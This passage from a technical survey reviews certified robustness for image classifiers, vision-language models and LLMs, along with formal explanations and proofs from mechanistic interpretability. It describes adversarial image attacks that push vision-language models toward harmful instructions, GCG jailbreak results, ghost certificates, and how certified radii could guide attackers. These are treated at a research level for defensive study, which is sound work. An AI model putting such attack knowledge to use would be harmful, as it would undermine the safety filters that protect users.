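| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on the worst mistakes | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The 64% at radius 1 is almost three times LipNeXt's 22.4%, though LipNeXt needs only one run per image and its guarantee has no chance of statistical failure. At the settings used for radius 0.5, accuracy on unperturbed images has also improved, from 67% in 2019 to 79%.

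The latest gains are less certain than they look. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. Their baselines may also understate how well Carlini's method performs. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes Carlini's original classifier as the large version of BEiT, which labels 88.6% of unperturbed images correctly. Hedayatnia and colleagues used the base version of BEiT's successor.

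The number of samples limits some of these figures. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image and noise of up to σ = 1, so they could not certify a radius above 3.2 even if every copy got the same label. To certify a radius of 3, at most three copies could get a different label.

### Why the guarantee weakens in high dimensions

All these radii are Euclidean, so like LipNeXt's they cover only tiny changes when an attacker alters every value at once. If the input has d values, a certificate of radius R covers such changes only up to R/√d per value. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) states this conversion as a theorem for any pair of such distance measures.

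For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by a third of one brightness step, and a radius of 3 allows about two steps. Certifying the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would take a Euclidean radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

A better proof cannot fix this for Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change to the input longer than R, some classifier with the same vote probabilities would change its label. Changing every input value by slightly more than R/√d moves the input farther than R, so certifying a larger ℓ∞ radius would require more information about the network or a different kind of noise.

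The problem is much milder for small images. On CIFAR-10, √d is only 55, and the classifier that Hedayatnia and colleagues trained has a certified accuracy of 62.8% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. The best interval-trained networks certify about 64% to 66% at 2/255, so smoothing nearly matches them at a slightly larger radius, although the smoothing figure comes from only 500 images.

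Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution pictures can also tolerate more noise. Suppose we enlarge a picture from 56 to 224 pixels per side by turning each pixel into a block of 16 identical ones. Averaging each block cuts the noise to a quarter, so a classifier could handle four times the original σ. The Euclidean radius and √d would both be four times as large, leaving the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. The ℓ∞ radius shrinks if the extra pixels contain fine detail that the classifier needs, because σ cannot grow as fast as √d in that case.

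### Vision-language models

A vision-language model writes a response to a picture and a text prompt. Attackers can alter the picture so that the model follows a harmful instruction it would normally refuse. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts smoothing to this threat.

The main difficulty is counting votes. If every differently worded response counted as its own label, almost no label would get a majority. Seferis and colleagues use a second language model to sort the responses into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", a robot's possible commands, or groups of responses with the same meaning.

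They tested the harmful/harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, an openly available vision-language model, with the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 as the judge. The text prompts were requests such as one for instructions for robbing a bank. They kept each prompt fixed and added noise with σ = 0.5 to the picture, so the certificate covers any change to the picture within the radius, but no change to the prompt.

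Seferis and colleagues conclude that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples are enough with minimal loss. They estimate that n copies give a fraction of about

1 − 1.64z/√n

of the radius that unlimited copies would give, where z is 3.29 for a failure probability of 0.001. The estimate assumes that p is above 0.7 for nearly all inputs. It predicts that 100 copies give 49% of the radius from 10,000 copies, and the experiments gave about 50%.

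Losing half the radius is a substantial reduction. Certified accuracy fell less, by about 15% compared with 10,000 copies. Seferis and colleagues give the radii mainly as ratios, but the caps in the earlier table also apply here. At σ = 0.5, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.6 with 10,000.

On four A100 processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000. Up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as a single ordinary response, because the processors could handle them all at once. These times assume that the operator has the hardware to itself, but a commercial service would normally use that capacity for other customers.

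The certificate also depends on the judge's mistakes. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge's error rate is below one half and that it is equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless responses. Under those assumptions, the certificate is valid even if the exact error rate is unknown. But a real judge may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose it labels 20% of harmful responses harmless and never mislabels a harmless one. If 45% of the responses are harmless, the judge will label 56% of all responses harmless (45% plus a fifth of the remaining 55%). The certificate would then be for a majority verdict of "harmless" that is stable but wrong, because most of the responses are harmful.

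Even with a correct judge, the proof guarantees only that a majority of the responses to noisy copies are harmless. At the edge of the certified radius, almost half could be harmful. Showing the user one of them at random would still be dangerous, so an operator would have to use the vote to decide whether to answer at all.

### Hiding and replacing words

Smoothing text requires a different kind of noise because Gaussian noise can't be added to words. A smoothing certificate is meant to hold for every prompt within a few edits of the original, whereas BEAVER bounds the responses to one exact prompt.

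In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead hide a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt, leaving the system prompt intact. They then take a majority vote on whether the model refuses or complies. They trained Llama-3-8B to handle prompts with hidden tokens. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 changed tokens.

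That radius is not valid. If 70% of the tokens are visible, each changed token appears in 70% of the copies. An attacker who finds one token that always determines the model's output when visible could therefore control 70% of the votes, which is enough to change the prediction.

The error is in the condition for a certificate. Let ρ be the share of copies in which every changed token is hidden. The paper's proof shows that the winner's lead must exceed 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem and the program use 1 − 2ρ. For one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4. A lead cannot exceed 1, so the method certifies no changes at this setting. With the 100,000 copies used, even the mistaken condition would allow at most seven changed tokens, so it cannot explain an average of 14.6.

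Hiding more tokens would allow a valid certificate. With only 10% visible, the correct condition permits up to six changed tokens. But the model then scored 34% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 68% when 70% of the tokens were visible.

The researchers also tested the defence against real attacks. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for text that defeats safety training, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result does not depend on the faulty theorem, but it covers only the attacks they tried.

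### Changing the picture and the text together

Separate certificates for the picture and the text do not guarantee protection against an attacker who changes both. Suppose 90% of noisy copies get the right label. A change to the picture might lower that share by 30 percentage points, and a change to the text might lower it by another 30. Either change alone would leave the majority correct, but both together could overturn it.

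In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive one certificate that covers changes to both the picture and the prompt. The attacker may move the picture by a limited Euclidean distance and add a limited number of tokens to the end of the prompt. The program adds Gaussian noise to the picture and replaces each added token with probability 0.25, choosing the new token at random. As in the proof for pictures, the researchers find the worst classifier consistent with the vote, but they consider all combinations of picture noise and text noise.

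They tested this on LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies pairs of pictures and text as safe or unsafe. From a collection of hateful memes, they selected 400 whose picture and text each looked safe alone but were unsafe together. The certificate has to show that an attacker cannot make the model classify such a pair as safe.

The reported averages cover the 100 cases for which at least one method could certify something. The combined method certified a picture radius of 3.76 with one added token, and an average of 3.07 added tokens. Certificates for picture changes alone reached a radius of 3.99, and those for added tokens alone reached 3.26 tokens. If the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, because changing one or two words is often enough to make unsafe text safe or safe text unsafe.

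The large radii for pictures depend on a very sensitive filter, which flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, or about one in 22,000. This threshold makes every radius 3.9σ larger than it would be under a majority vote. With σ = 1, an input that looks unsafe in half its copies gets a radius of 3.9 instead of zero. The certificate is valid for that filter, but the filter would also reject a harmless input if one copy in 20,000 looked unsafe. An operator would need to test about 100,000 copies, and find none that look unsafe, to establish with 99% confidence that an input is below the threshold.

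Certification took about 500 seconds per input on one H100 processor, using 10,000 copies at each of several text budgets. A faster version took 44 seconds and certified smaller changes.

Delattre and colleagues also attacked 20 examples. At the certified limits, the attack made about 74% of noisy copies look safe. Tripling the limit on the picture raised this to 77%, and allowing four extra tokens raised it to 90%. To break the filter, an attack would have to make more than 99.995% of the copies look safe. There is a wide gap between the proven bound and what the attack achieved, but it is unclear from this test whether the bound is loose or the attack is weak.

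### Can an attacked input get a certificate?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates of this kind can give users a false sense of security. A certificate shows only that the label stays the same near a given input, not that the label is correct or the input is genuine. If an attacker has already moved a picture well inside the region of a wrong label, the program will certify the wrong label. Their simplest example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75, which is useless even though it certifies every input.

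In a more worrying case, researchers showed in January 2026 that imperceptible changes to ImageNet pictures could make certified classifiers give a wrong label and a larger radius than for the original. They call the results ghost certificates. A user who treated a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy input would trust the altered picture more than the original.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) had already answered part of this criticism. Suppose a system rejects every input it cannot certify at radius ε, and an attacker can move a picture by at most ε. If the system accepts the attacked picture, the original lies within ε of it and must have the same label.

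Ghost certificates do not contradict this theorem. If the original and the attacked picture have different labels, their certified regions cannot overlap, so the pictures must be at least as far apart as the sum of the two radii. If the original has a radius of 0.5 and the ghost has 0.6, the attacker must have changed the picture by at least 1.1. Apart from rare sampling errors, every ghost certificate therefore comes from an attacker who exceeded the limit the guarantee assumes. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays the same if the attacker stays within the limit.

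Mangal and colleagues also show what certified accuracy means for a whole system. A classifier with 64% certified accuracy at radius 1 will, apart from sampling error, classify at least 64% of similar pictures correctly whatever an attacker does within that radius. This assumes that pictures with different correct labels are at least 2 apart, which is reasonable for photographs at such small radii. The useless classifier would do badly on this measure, because certified accuracy counts only correct labels. But researchers can calculate certified accuracy only on test images whose correct labels they know. An operator who receives a new picture sees a predicted label and a radius, and can't tell whether the picture is among the 64%.

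The remaining dispute is whether a fixed distance is a sensible limit on attackers. Mangal and colleagues defend it as a minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to withstand larger ones. They add that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person". Using another neural network to judge similarity would not help, because an attacker could fool that network too. The judge in the vision-language experiments has a similar weakness.

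These are good reasons to use fixed distances when comparing classifiers, but weaker reasons to rely on a certificate for security, because a real attacker only has to avoid being noticed. Changing every value in an ImageNet photograph by two brightness steps moves it a Euclidean distance of 3.04. Few people would see the difference, but the changed photograph is outside a certified radius of 3, which the best system in the ImageNet comparison reaches for only 29% of images. Rotating or shifting the photograph can move it much further.

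Certificates can also help attackers. Cullen and colleagues note that an attacker can use a published radius to work out how far to move an input before a search is worth starting, and they recommend showing radii only to trusted users.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that companies have not widely adopted certified defences, even though deployed models remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. They think smoothing requires too much computation to check inputs in live use, and favour networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity. Cullen and colleagues put more weight on smoothing's flexibility, since it works with almost any architecture and the model can process the noisy copies of an input in parallel.

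## Explanations of single predictions proved sufficient

A robustness certificate covers a region in which every input value can change. If the label changes somewhere in that region, a verifier can still look for input values that, if held fixed, would prevent the change. For a picture of a seven, these might be 200 of the 784 pixels, and the other 584 could then all vary by up to ε without changing the label.

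Researchers call a set of features a sufficient explanation if those features are enough to guarantee the prediction. A feature is one input to the model, such as a pixel or a person's age. The specification is the same as for ordinary robustness, except that only the features outside the explanation can vary.

### Minimal sets and smallest sets

The full set of features is always sufficient because nothing is left to vary, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for small sufficient sets and judge them by one of two standards. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one feature would lose the guarantee, and it is smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer features.

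Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when the applicant's score is above zero, and an applicant scores 5. Within the permitted region, changes in income can lower the score by up to 4, changes in age by up to 2 and changes in debt by up to 2, and these effects add up.

| Features held fixed | Lowest possible score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | no |
| Age | −1 | no |
| Debt | −1 | no |
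| Age and debt | 1 | yes |
| Income | 1 | yes |

Age and debt together form a minimal set, because neither is sufficient alone. But the smallest set is income by itself.

### One verifier call per feature

The standard algorithm starts with every feature in the explanation and tries to free them one at a time:

1. It picks a feature and asks a verifier whether the label stays the same when this feature varies along with all those already freed.
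2. If the verifier proves that it does, the algorithm frees the feature permanently.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the feature stays in the explanation.
4. The algorithm moves on until it has tried every feature once.

The result is always sufficient, and it is minimal if the verifier never timed out. It also depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. In the loan example, an algorithm that starts with income frees it and then has to keep age and debt. An algorithm that starts with age frees age and debt and keeps only income.

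Explaining one prediction takes 784 verifier calls for an MNIST digit and 150,528 for an ImageNet photograph, or 50,176 if the three colour values of each pixel vary together. With a limit of one minute per call, the worst case is 13 hours for the digit and 105 days for the photograph (35 days by pixel). The calls get harder as features are freed, because each freed feature adds to the effective input dimension. Finding a smallest set of features by trying every possible set would be hopeless, since a digit has about 10^236 sets.

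Checking the features separately, in parallel, does not solve the problem. In the loan example, any one feature can vary safely on its own, but varying all three together can lower the score to −3.

### From 60 neurons to 230,000

*VeriX* (2022) used the one-at-a-time method, starting with the pixels the network seemed least sensitive to. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced its successor, VeriX+, which tests blocks of pixels. If the verifier proves that a whole block can vary, one call frees all of it. If not, the program halves the block and tries again. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that researchers could compute minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On larger networks the explanations were still sufficient, but they could include some pixels only because the verifier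 had failed to free them.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, sped up each call by shrinking the network. Some neurons barely change over the region. Suppose two of them stay between 0.98 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer adds twice the first and subtracts the second. Their joint contribution lies between 0.96 and 1.02, so the smaller network can drop both and add that range instead. Its outputs are ranges that contain the original network's outputs, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a proof fails, the program runs the counterexample through the original network, and if the label changes there too, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise the program restores some of the neurons and tries again.

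This cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 31 to 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. Both methods produce the same explanation if they run to the end. With a limit of 100 seconds on MNIST, the explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard algorithm.

*FAME* uses CROWN's linear bounds to free many pixels in one step. For each rival label, the bounds give every pixel a fixed cap on how much varying it can raise the rival's score relative to the correct label's. The caps add up as in the loan example, so the program can free any set of pixels whose total stays within the margin. With ten labels, the set has to satisfy this condition for all nine rivals, and finding the largest such set is NP-hard. A simple rule that takes the pixels with the smallest caps first came within about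 nine pixels of the best answer on average and was 9 to 12 times faster.

The bounds are tighter when fewer pixels can vary. FAME therefore bounds a region in which only a limited number of additional pixels can change, frees some of them, and repeats. VeriX+ can then try to free the remaining pixels. The table gives the average explanation size in pixels and the average time on a laptop processor, with ε = 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs.

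| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME alone was faster on all four networks, but its explanations were larger on one of them. Even with its exact verifier, VeriX+ could free at most nine more pixels on average after FAME had finished. Unless that verifier often ran out of time, loose bounds added few pixels to these explanations. Most of the remaining pixels were needed, given the ones already freed. Freeing different pixels might have left far fewer, as the 56-pixel difference on the first network suggests.

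De Palma and his co-authors worked with much larger networks, of about 230,000 ReLUs, from research on certified training. With a limit of one minute per verifier call, the standard method ran for hours on each image and never found a counterexample, so every pixel in those explanations was included because the verifier had run out of time. The explanation for one digit covered so much of the image that the researchers considered it too large to be meaningful.

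The program FaVeX saves time by reusing the verifier's earlier case splits, since consecutive calls often differ by a single pixel. It also sorts the pixels into three groups: those it has proved can vary, those with a counterexample, and those it could not decide. It lets the undecided pixels vary in later calls, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same digit, the counterexample pixels covered a small area and suggested a recognisable way to turn it into another digit.

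The second and third groups together are still a sufficient explanation. However, a counterexample can change the undecided pixels as well as the one under test, and the undecided pixels might change the label by themselves. A pixel in the counterexample group may therefore not be decisive.

### Additive models

None of these programs guarantees a smallest set. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, found a fast way to get one by restricting the architecture. A neural additive model is a sum of small networks that each read one feature, so the loan model is an example:

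score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(age) + f₃(debt)

Because each network takes only one input, a verifier can quickly narrow down how far each feature could lower the score. The program frees the features in order, starting with the one that could lower the score least. In the loan example, it frees age and debt and keeps income, which is the smallest sufficient set.

In an additive model, the guarantee still holds if a fixed feature is swapped for one that could weaken the prediction more when left free. The program can therefore always find a smallest set by ranking features by how much they could weaken the prediction, then finding how many from the top it must fix. It searches for that number by repeated halving, so 30 features need about five calls on the full model.

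On a breast cancer dataset, the new method's explanations averaged 4 features and took 36 seconds, while the standard algorithm's had about 16 features and took more than ten minutes. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the new method's explanations averaged 5.6 features, compared with 9.5 for the better of two versions of the standard algorithm, but took longer (318 seconds instead of 250).

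### What interactions do to the problem

An additive model cannot learn that debt matters more when income is low. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied models whose component networks can each take several features as input. They proved that finding a smallest sufficient set of features is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for these models, as it is for neural networks in general, even if the number of features per component is capped at some constant.

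The problem is to decide whether there is a set of at most B features such that every permitted input that agrees on those features gets the same label. Checking a candidate set takes a verifier call, so it is not quick, unlike checking a solution to a 3-SAT formula. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems with this "there is … such that every …" form. Under standard assumptions, no method can solve the hardest problems in this class with only polynomially many verifier calls.

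The proof turns a logical formula into a model. In "(A and B and C) or (A and not B)", for example, each bracket becomes a component that outputs 1 if the bracket is true and 0 if not. The model adds these outputs to a constant of −½, so the total is positive exactly when the formula is true.

For the input where A, B and C are all true, the smallest sufficient set is A and C, because when those two are true, the first bracket holds if B is true and the second holds if B is false. Neither bracket consists of just A and C, so finding this set means working out how the brackets combine. For long formulas, this is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even if every bracket is short.

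The theorem doesn't establish how many features a component must read before the problem becomes this hard. Most of the experiments use pairs, which may be easier.

Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around the difficulty. The first is a stricter standard that gives each component its own copy of any shared feature. Suppose two components share a feature that can be 0 or 1. The first component outputs −2 when the feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and the second outputs 3 when it is 0 and −2 when it is 1. Their sum is always 1, but with separate copies it could be −4. As with interval arithmetic, ignoring the fact that the input is shared makes the bound too low. The resulting explanations are still sufficient, but smaller ones may exist. Explanations found under the stricter standard were smaller on average than the standard algorithm's on only four of nine datasets.

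The other way is to allow interactions only within small, separate groups of features. The program can then treat each group as one component and find a true smallest set. These sets were smaller on average than the standard algorithm's on all nine datasets. On HELOC they contained 21% of the features and took 12 minutes to find, compared with at least 55% and 50 minutes. Exhaustive search is impractical even at this scale. It finished none of 200 cases on a German credit dataset with 20 features.

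### What the restrictions cost

Allowing interactions usually made the models more accurate and the explanations slower. On California housing data, a purely additive model had 86.2% accuracy and took an average of 6 seconds per explanation. Allowing pairs of features to interact within small groups raised accuracy to 87.8% and the time to 50 seconds. Allowing all pairs to interact raised them to 88.9% and 72 seconds. On a bike-sharing dataset, going from pairs to groups of four interacting features raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the program then finished only 32% of cases within its one-hour limit.

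Refaeli and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, detected which features interacted, and built additive models with only those interactions. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on a diabetes dataset and from 86.9% to 83.6% on a heart disease dataset. The test sets contain only 154 and 61 patients, so these drops amount to four patients and two, too few to estimate the loss of accuracy reliably. The proved explanations apply to the additive models, not to the networks they replaced.

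None of the nine datasets has more than 30 features. Refaeli and colleagues write that verifiers "still do not scale to state-of-the-art neural networks". Their method greatly reduces the number of verifier calls, but each call still works only on networks the verifier can handle.

### Does a sufficient set explain a prediction?

The main alternatives to formal explanations are heuristic methods. LIME and SHAP give every feature an importance score, and Anchors uses random samples to look for a set of features that nearly always preserves the label. Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev, two leading advocates of formal explanations, argue that trustworthy AI needs explanations with guarantees, especially in safety-critical uses.

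A model with the score 1 − 10 × ReLU(x − 0.05) shows how a heuristic can mislead. At x = 0, the score is flat, so a method that uses only the local slope gives x no importance. Yet raising x to 0.2 lowers the score from 1 to −0.5 and changes the label.

In the abstraction experiments, Bassan and colleagues found that the sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of MNIST images, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 images. Sampling was unreliable even for additive models. When they replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 25% to 31% of the explanations on two credit datasets were sufficient. These tests are strict, because a single counterexample fails a set that works almost everywhere. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the proofs took minutes or hours.

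Proving that an explanation is sufficient does not show that it helps anyone. Researchers in this field mostly compare explanations by size and computing time, assuming that smaller ones are more meaningful. *FAME* treats size as the only measure of quality, since sufficiency is already guaranteed. Neither measure shows whether a person who sees the highlighted pixels can predict the model's behaviour or notice its mistakes, which would take a study with users to test.

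Two proved explanations of the same prediction can also differ. For one patient whom the heart disease model classified as healthy, Refaeli and colleagues found a sufficient set of five features: chest-pain type, resting ECG, exercise-induced angina, the slope of one ECG segment and thalassemia status. The standard algorithm found a set of eight that included the patient's sex but not thalassemia status. Both proofs are valid, so neither establishes whether thalassemia status was a reason for the prediction. Refaeli and colleagues say that no sufficient set has fewer than five features, but their method proves this only under the stricter standard, so an ordinary sufficient set could be smaller.

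The explanation also depends heavily on the chosen region. All five features in the shorter list are categorical. The continuous measurements could vary by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which gave them little chance to change the prediction. When Refaeli and colleagues let these measurements vary over the full range in the training data, the average explanation for this dataset grew from 29% of the features to 61%.

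The same is true of images. With ε = 0.05, the proof covers changes to a pixel outside the explanation of up to a twentieth of the range from black to white, which doesn't include blanking it out. The proof therefore doesn't show that the network ignored everything except the 114 highlighted pixels, though someone looking at them may assume it did. If ε is so small that no allowed change to the image alters the label, the smallest sufficient explanation contains no pixels.

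## Proofs based on how a model works internally

A sufficient set of pixels shows which inputs determine one prediction, but not how the network uses them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out. Someone who knows the algorithm may be able to prove how well the network performs without running it on every input.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on very small transformers. Its specification is a lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs, so it isn't limited to inputs near particular examples.

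### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head, no other layers and about 8,300 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them with different random seeds. There are only about 17 million possible sequences, so they could test every network on all of them, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

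The networks find the largest number in two steps:

1. The head gives more attention to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so a number that is 5 higher than another gets almost 500 times as much weight.
2. The head copies the number that gets the most attention to the output.

The other parts of the network do very little. Average accuracy was still 99.93% when the researchers removed the effect of a number's position on attention. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers in a sequence are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

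### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights and a theorem that, for any network with this design, the number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run. They compared 102 strategies, four of which appear in the table.

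| What the program checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 34-million-operation proof works because attention takes a weighted average. To cover the sequence 50, 12, 7, 31, the program checks sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original sequence right, because the original is a mixture of them. The program assumes the worst order of the numbers, which somewhat lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

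The shortest proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to. They count a sequence as an error if they can't establish that the model gets it right.

Separating out averages doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation. Suppose the margin is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. When the first part is 0, the second is about 10, and when the first is 10, the second is about 0. The second part also varies by up to 0.5 for other reasons. The sum is always at least 9.5, but adding the two parts' separate minimums gives a lower bound of −0.5. If the program first moves the second part's average for each value of the shared number into the first part, the first part becomes 10 in both cases. The second part then contains only the variation of up to 0.5, so the lower bound rises to 9.5.

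The savings are much larger for longer sequences. With 20 numbers, running the model on every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which no computer could perform. The proof based on three different numbers still guaranteed an average of 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes, compared with 99.5% estimated from samples.

### Where the explanations ran out

Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound the copying step with less computation, so they had to multiply out its matrices in full. They think this is partly because they don't know how the network copies with so few dimensions.

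The researchers had a different problem with attention. The pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the combined attention matrix, so leaving out the rest causes little error. But the combined matrix is a product of several smaller ones. When they simplified each of these separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error limit was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee became worthless. They call this problem compounding structureless noise.

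*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The networks add two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. For each possible answer, the layer approximates the area under a wave-shaped curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. The area is largest for the correct answer.

This explanation gives a limit on the layer's approximation error without running any of the 3,481 possible inputs. For the main network, the limit was 48% to 70% of the average size of the area, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The proof assumes that the curve moves away from each rectangle's height as fast as it can and that none of the errors cancel. Where the curve is straight, a rectangle centred on its neuron is too high on one side and too low on the other by the same amount, so the true error is zero. Yip and colleagues attribute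 the gap to their incomplete understanding of the numerical integration, since they had no efficient way to calculate how much the errors cancel.

A better explanation of how a model works can lead to a better proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that had learned tasks such as combining two rearrangements of five objects, and turned competing explanations of these networks into proofs about their accuracy. The paper's new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did.

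### Certifying a mechanism near one input

The reverse approach is to prove that an observed mechanism is stable. Interpretability researchers usually describe an attention head by what it does on particular prompts, but it might behave differently on a slightly different input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to prove that a head still gives the most attention to the same token when every number in the tokens' embeddings can change by up to ε.

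One method uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. From the ranges alone, the second could equal the first at 0.5. But the first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second can be at most 0.3 and the first must be larger.

The table gives the share of cases certified and the share in which an attack found no counterexample. The first four rows concern the most-attended token, and the last two concern the model's output.

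| Model and claim | ε | Certified | Survived attack | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 |
| BERT-tiny, positive or negative review | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 |
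| GPT-2 small, next token among 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 |

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, but most of these figures are not strictly proven. Beyond the first layer, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation and has to bound the error. Zhang and colleagues estimated that error from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample to a certified claim in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can still be too low. Their rigorous formula for the error gave a value at least 75 times the sampled one on a small four-layer network.

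The last row also excludes most of GPT-2's vocabulary. When the researchers included all of its roughly 50,000 tokens, the certified share fell from 90% to 40%.

The first-layer results are rigorous and add to an earlier finding by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who identified two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated word. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts. At ε = 0.0005, they certified one head on every prompt and the other on only one. The second head was already less reliable, since it attended to the expected token on only 36 of the unaltered prompts. At ε = 0.002, they could not certify either head on any prompt, even though that radius is only a few per cent of the distance to the nearest other token.

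### Proving that an edit removed a skill

Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability by switching off part of a network, and then test whether the ability is gone. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* that no finite set of tests can establish that it is gone if the tests follow a fixed procedure and use only the model's outputs. Three ReLUs can produce a function that is exactly zero everywhere except for a narrow spike between two test points, so an edited network can pass every test and still have the ability on inputs within the spike.

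They built a network with such a spike, and the network passed tests at 40,401 points. Ordinary training also produced surviving pockets, which an exact solver found in 3 of 160 small networks with four or five inputs. The pockets took up less than 0.00015% of the input space.

A certified edit comes with proofs that one skill is absent and another still works throughout a region of inputs. The exact solver could produce these proofs only for tiny transformers without softmax. Checking a single claim under noise took 230 seconds for a transformer with eight numbers per token, and exceeded the five-minute limit for one with 12.

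Uddin and colleagues therefore used CROWN on a standard transformer with two layers, four heads and 64 numbers per token. CROWN certified all three claims they tested, with 448 embedding values varying at once. It certified the removal up to a radius of 0.0091, and the first successful attack came at 0.03. For the two claims about the preserved skill, the certified radii were 0.0079 and 0.0098, and attacks succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1, so the true limits could be roughly 3 to 10 times larger than the certified ones. Changing a single token moves the embedding about 324 times as far as the certified removal radius.

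The researchers could not find a separate set of heads and neurons responsible for the skill in this transformer, so they removed the skill by blocking attention at certain positions. The proof therefore covers the effect of the edit but does not explain how the skill worked. The method also needs a precise test for the skill, such as whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks, and there may be no such test for real harmful abilities.

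### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' study, is working on heuristic arguments, a weaker standard than proof. These arguments estimate a network's behaviour from its weights but can rely on unproven assumptions that certain quantities are independent. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification.

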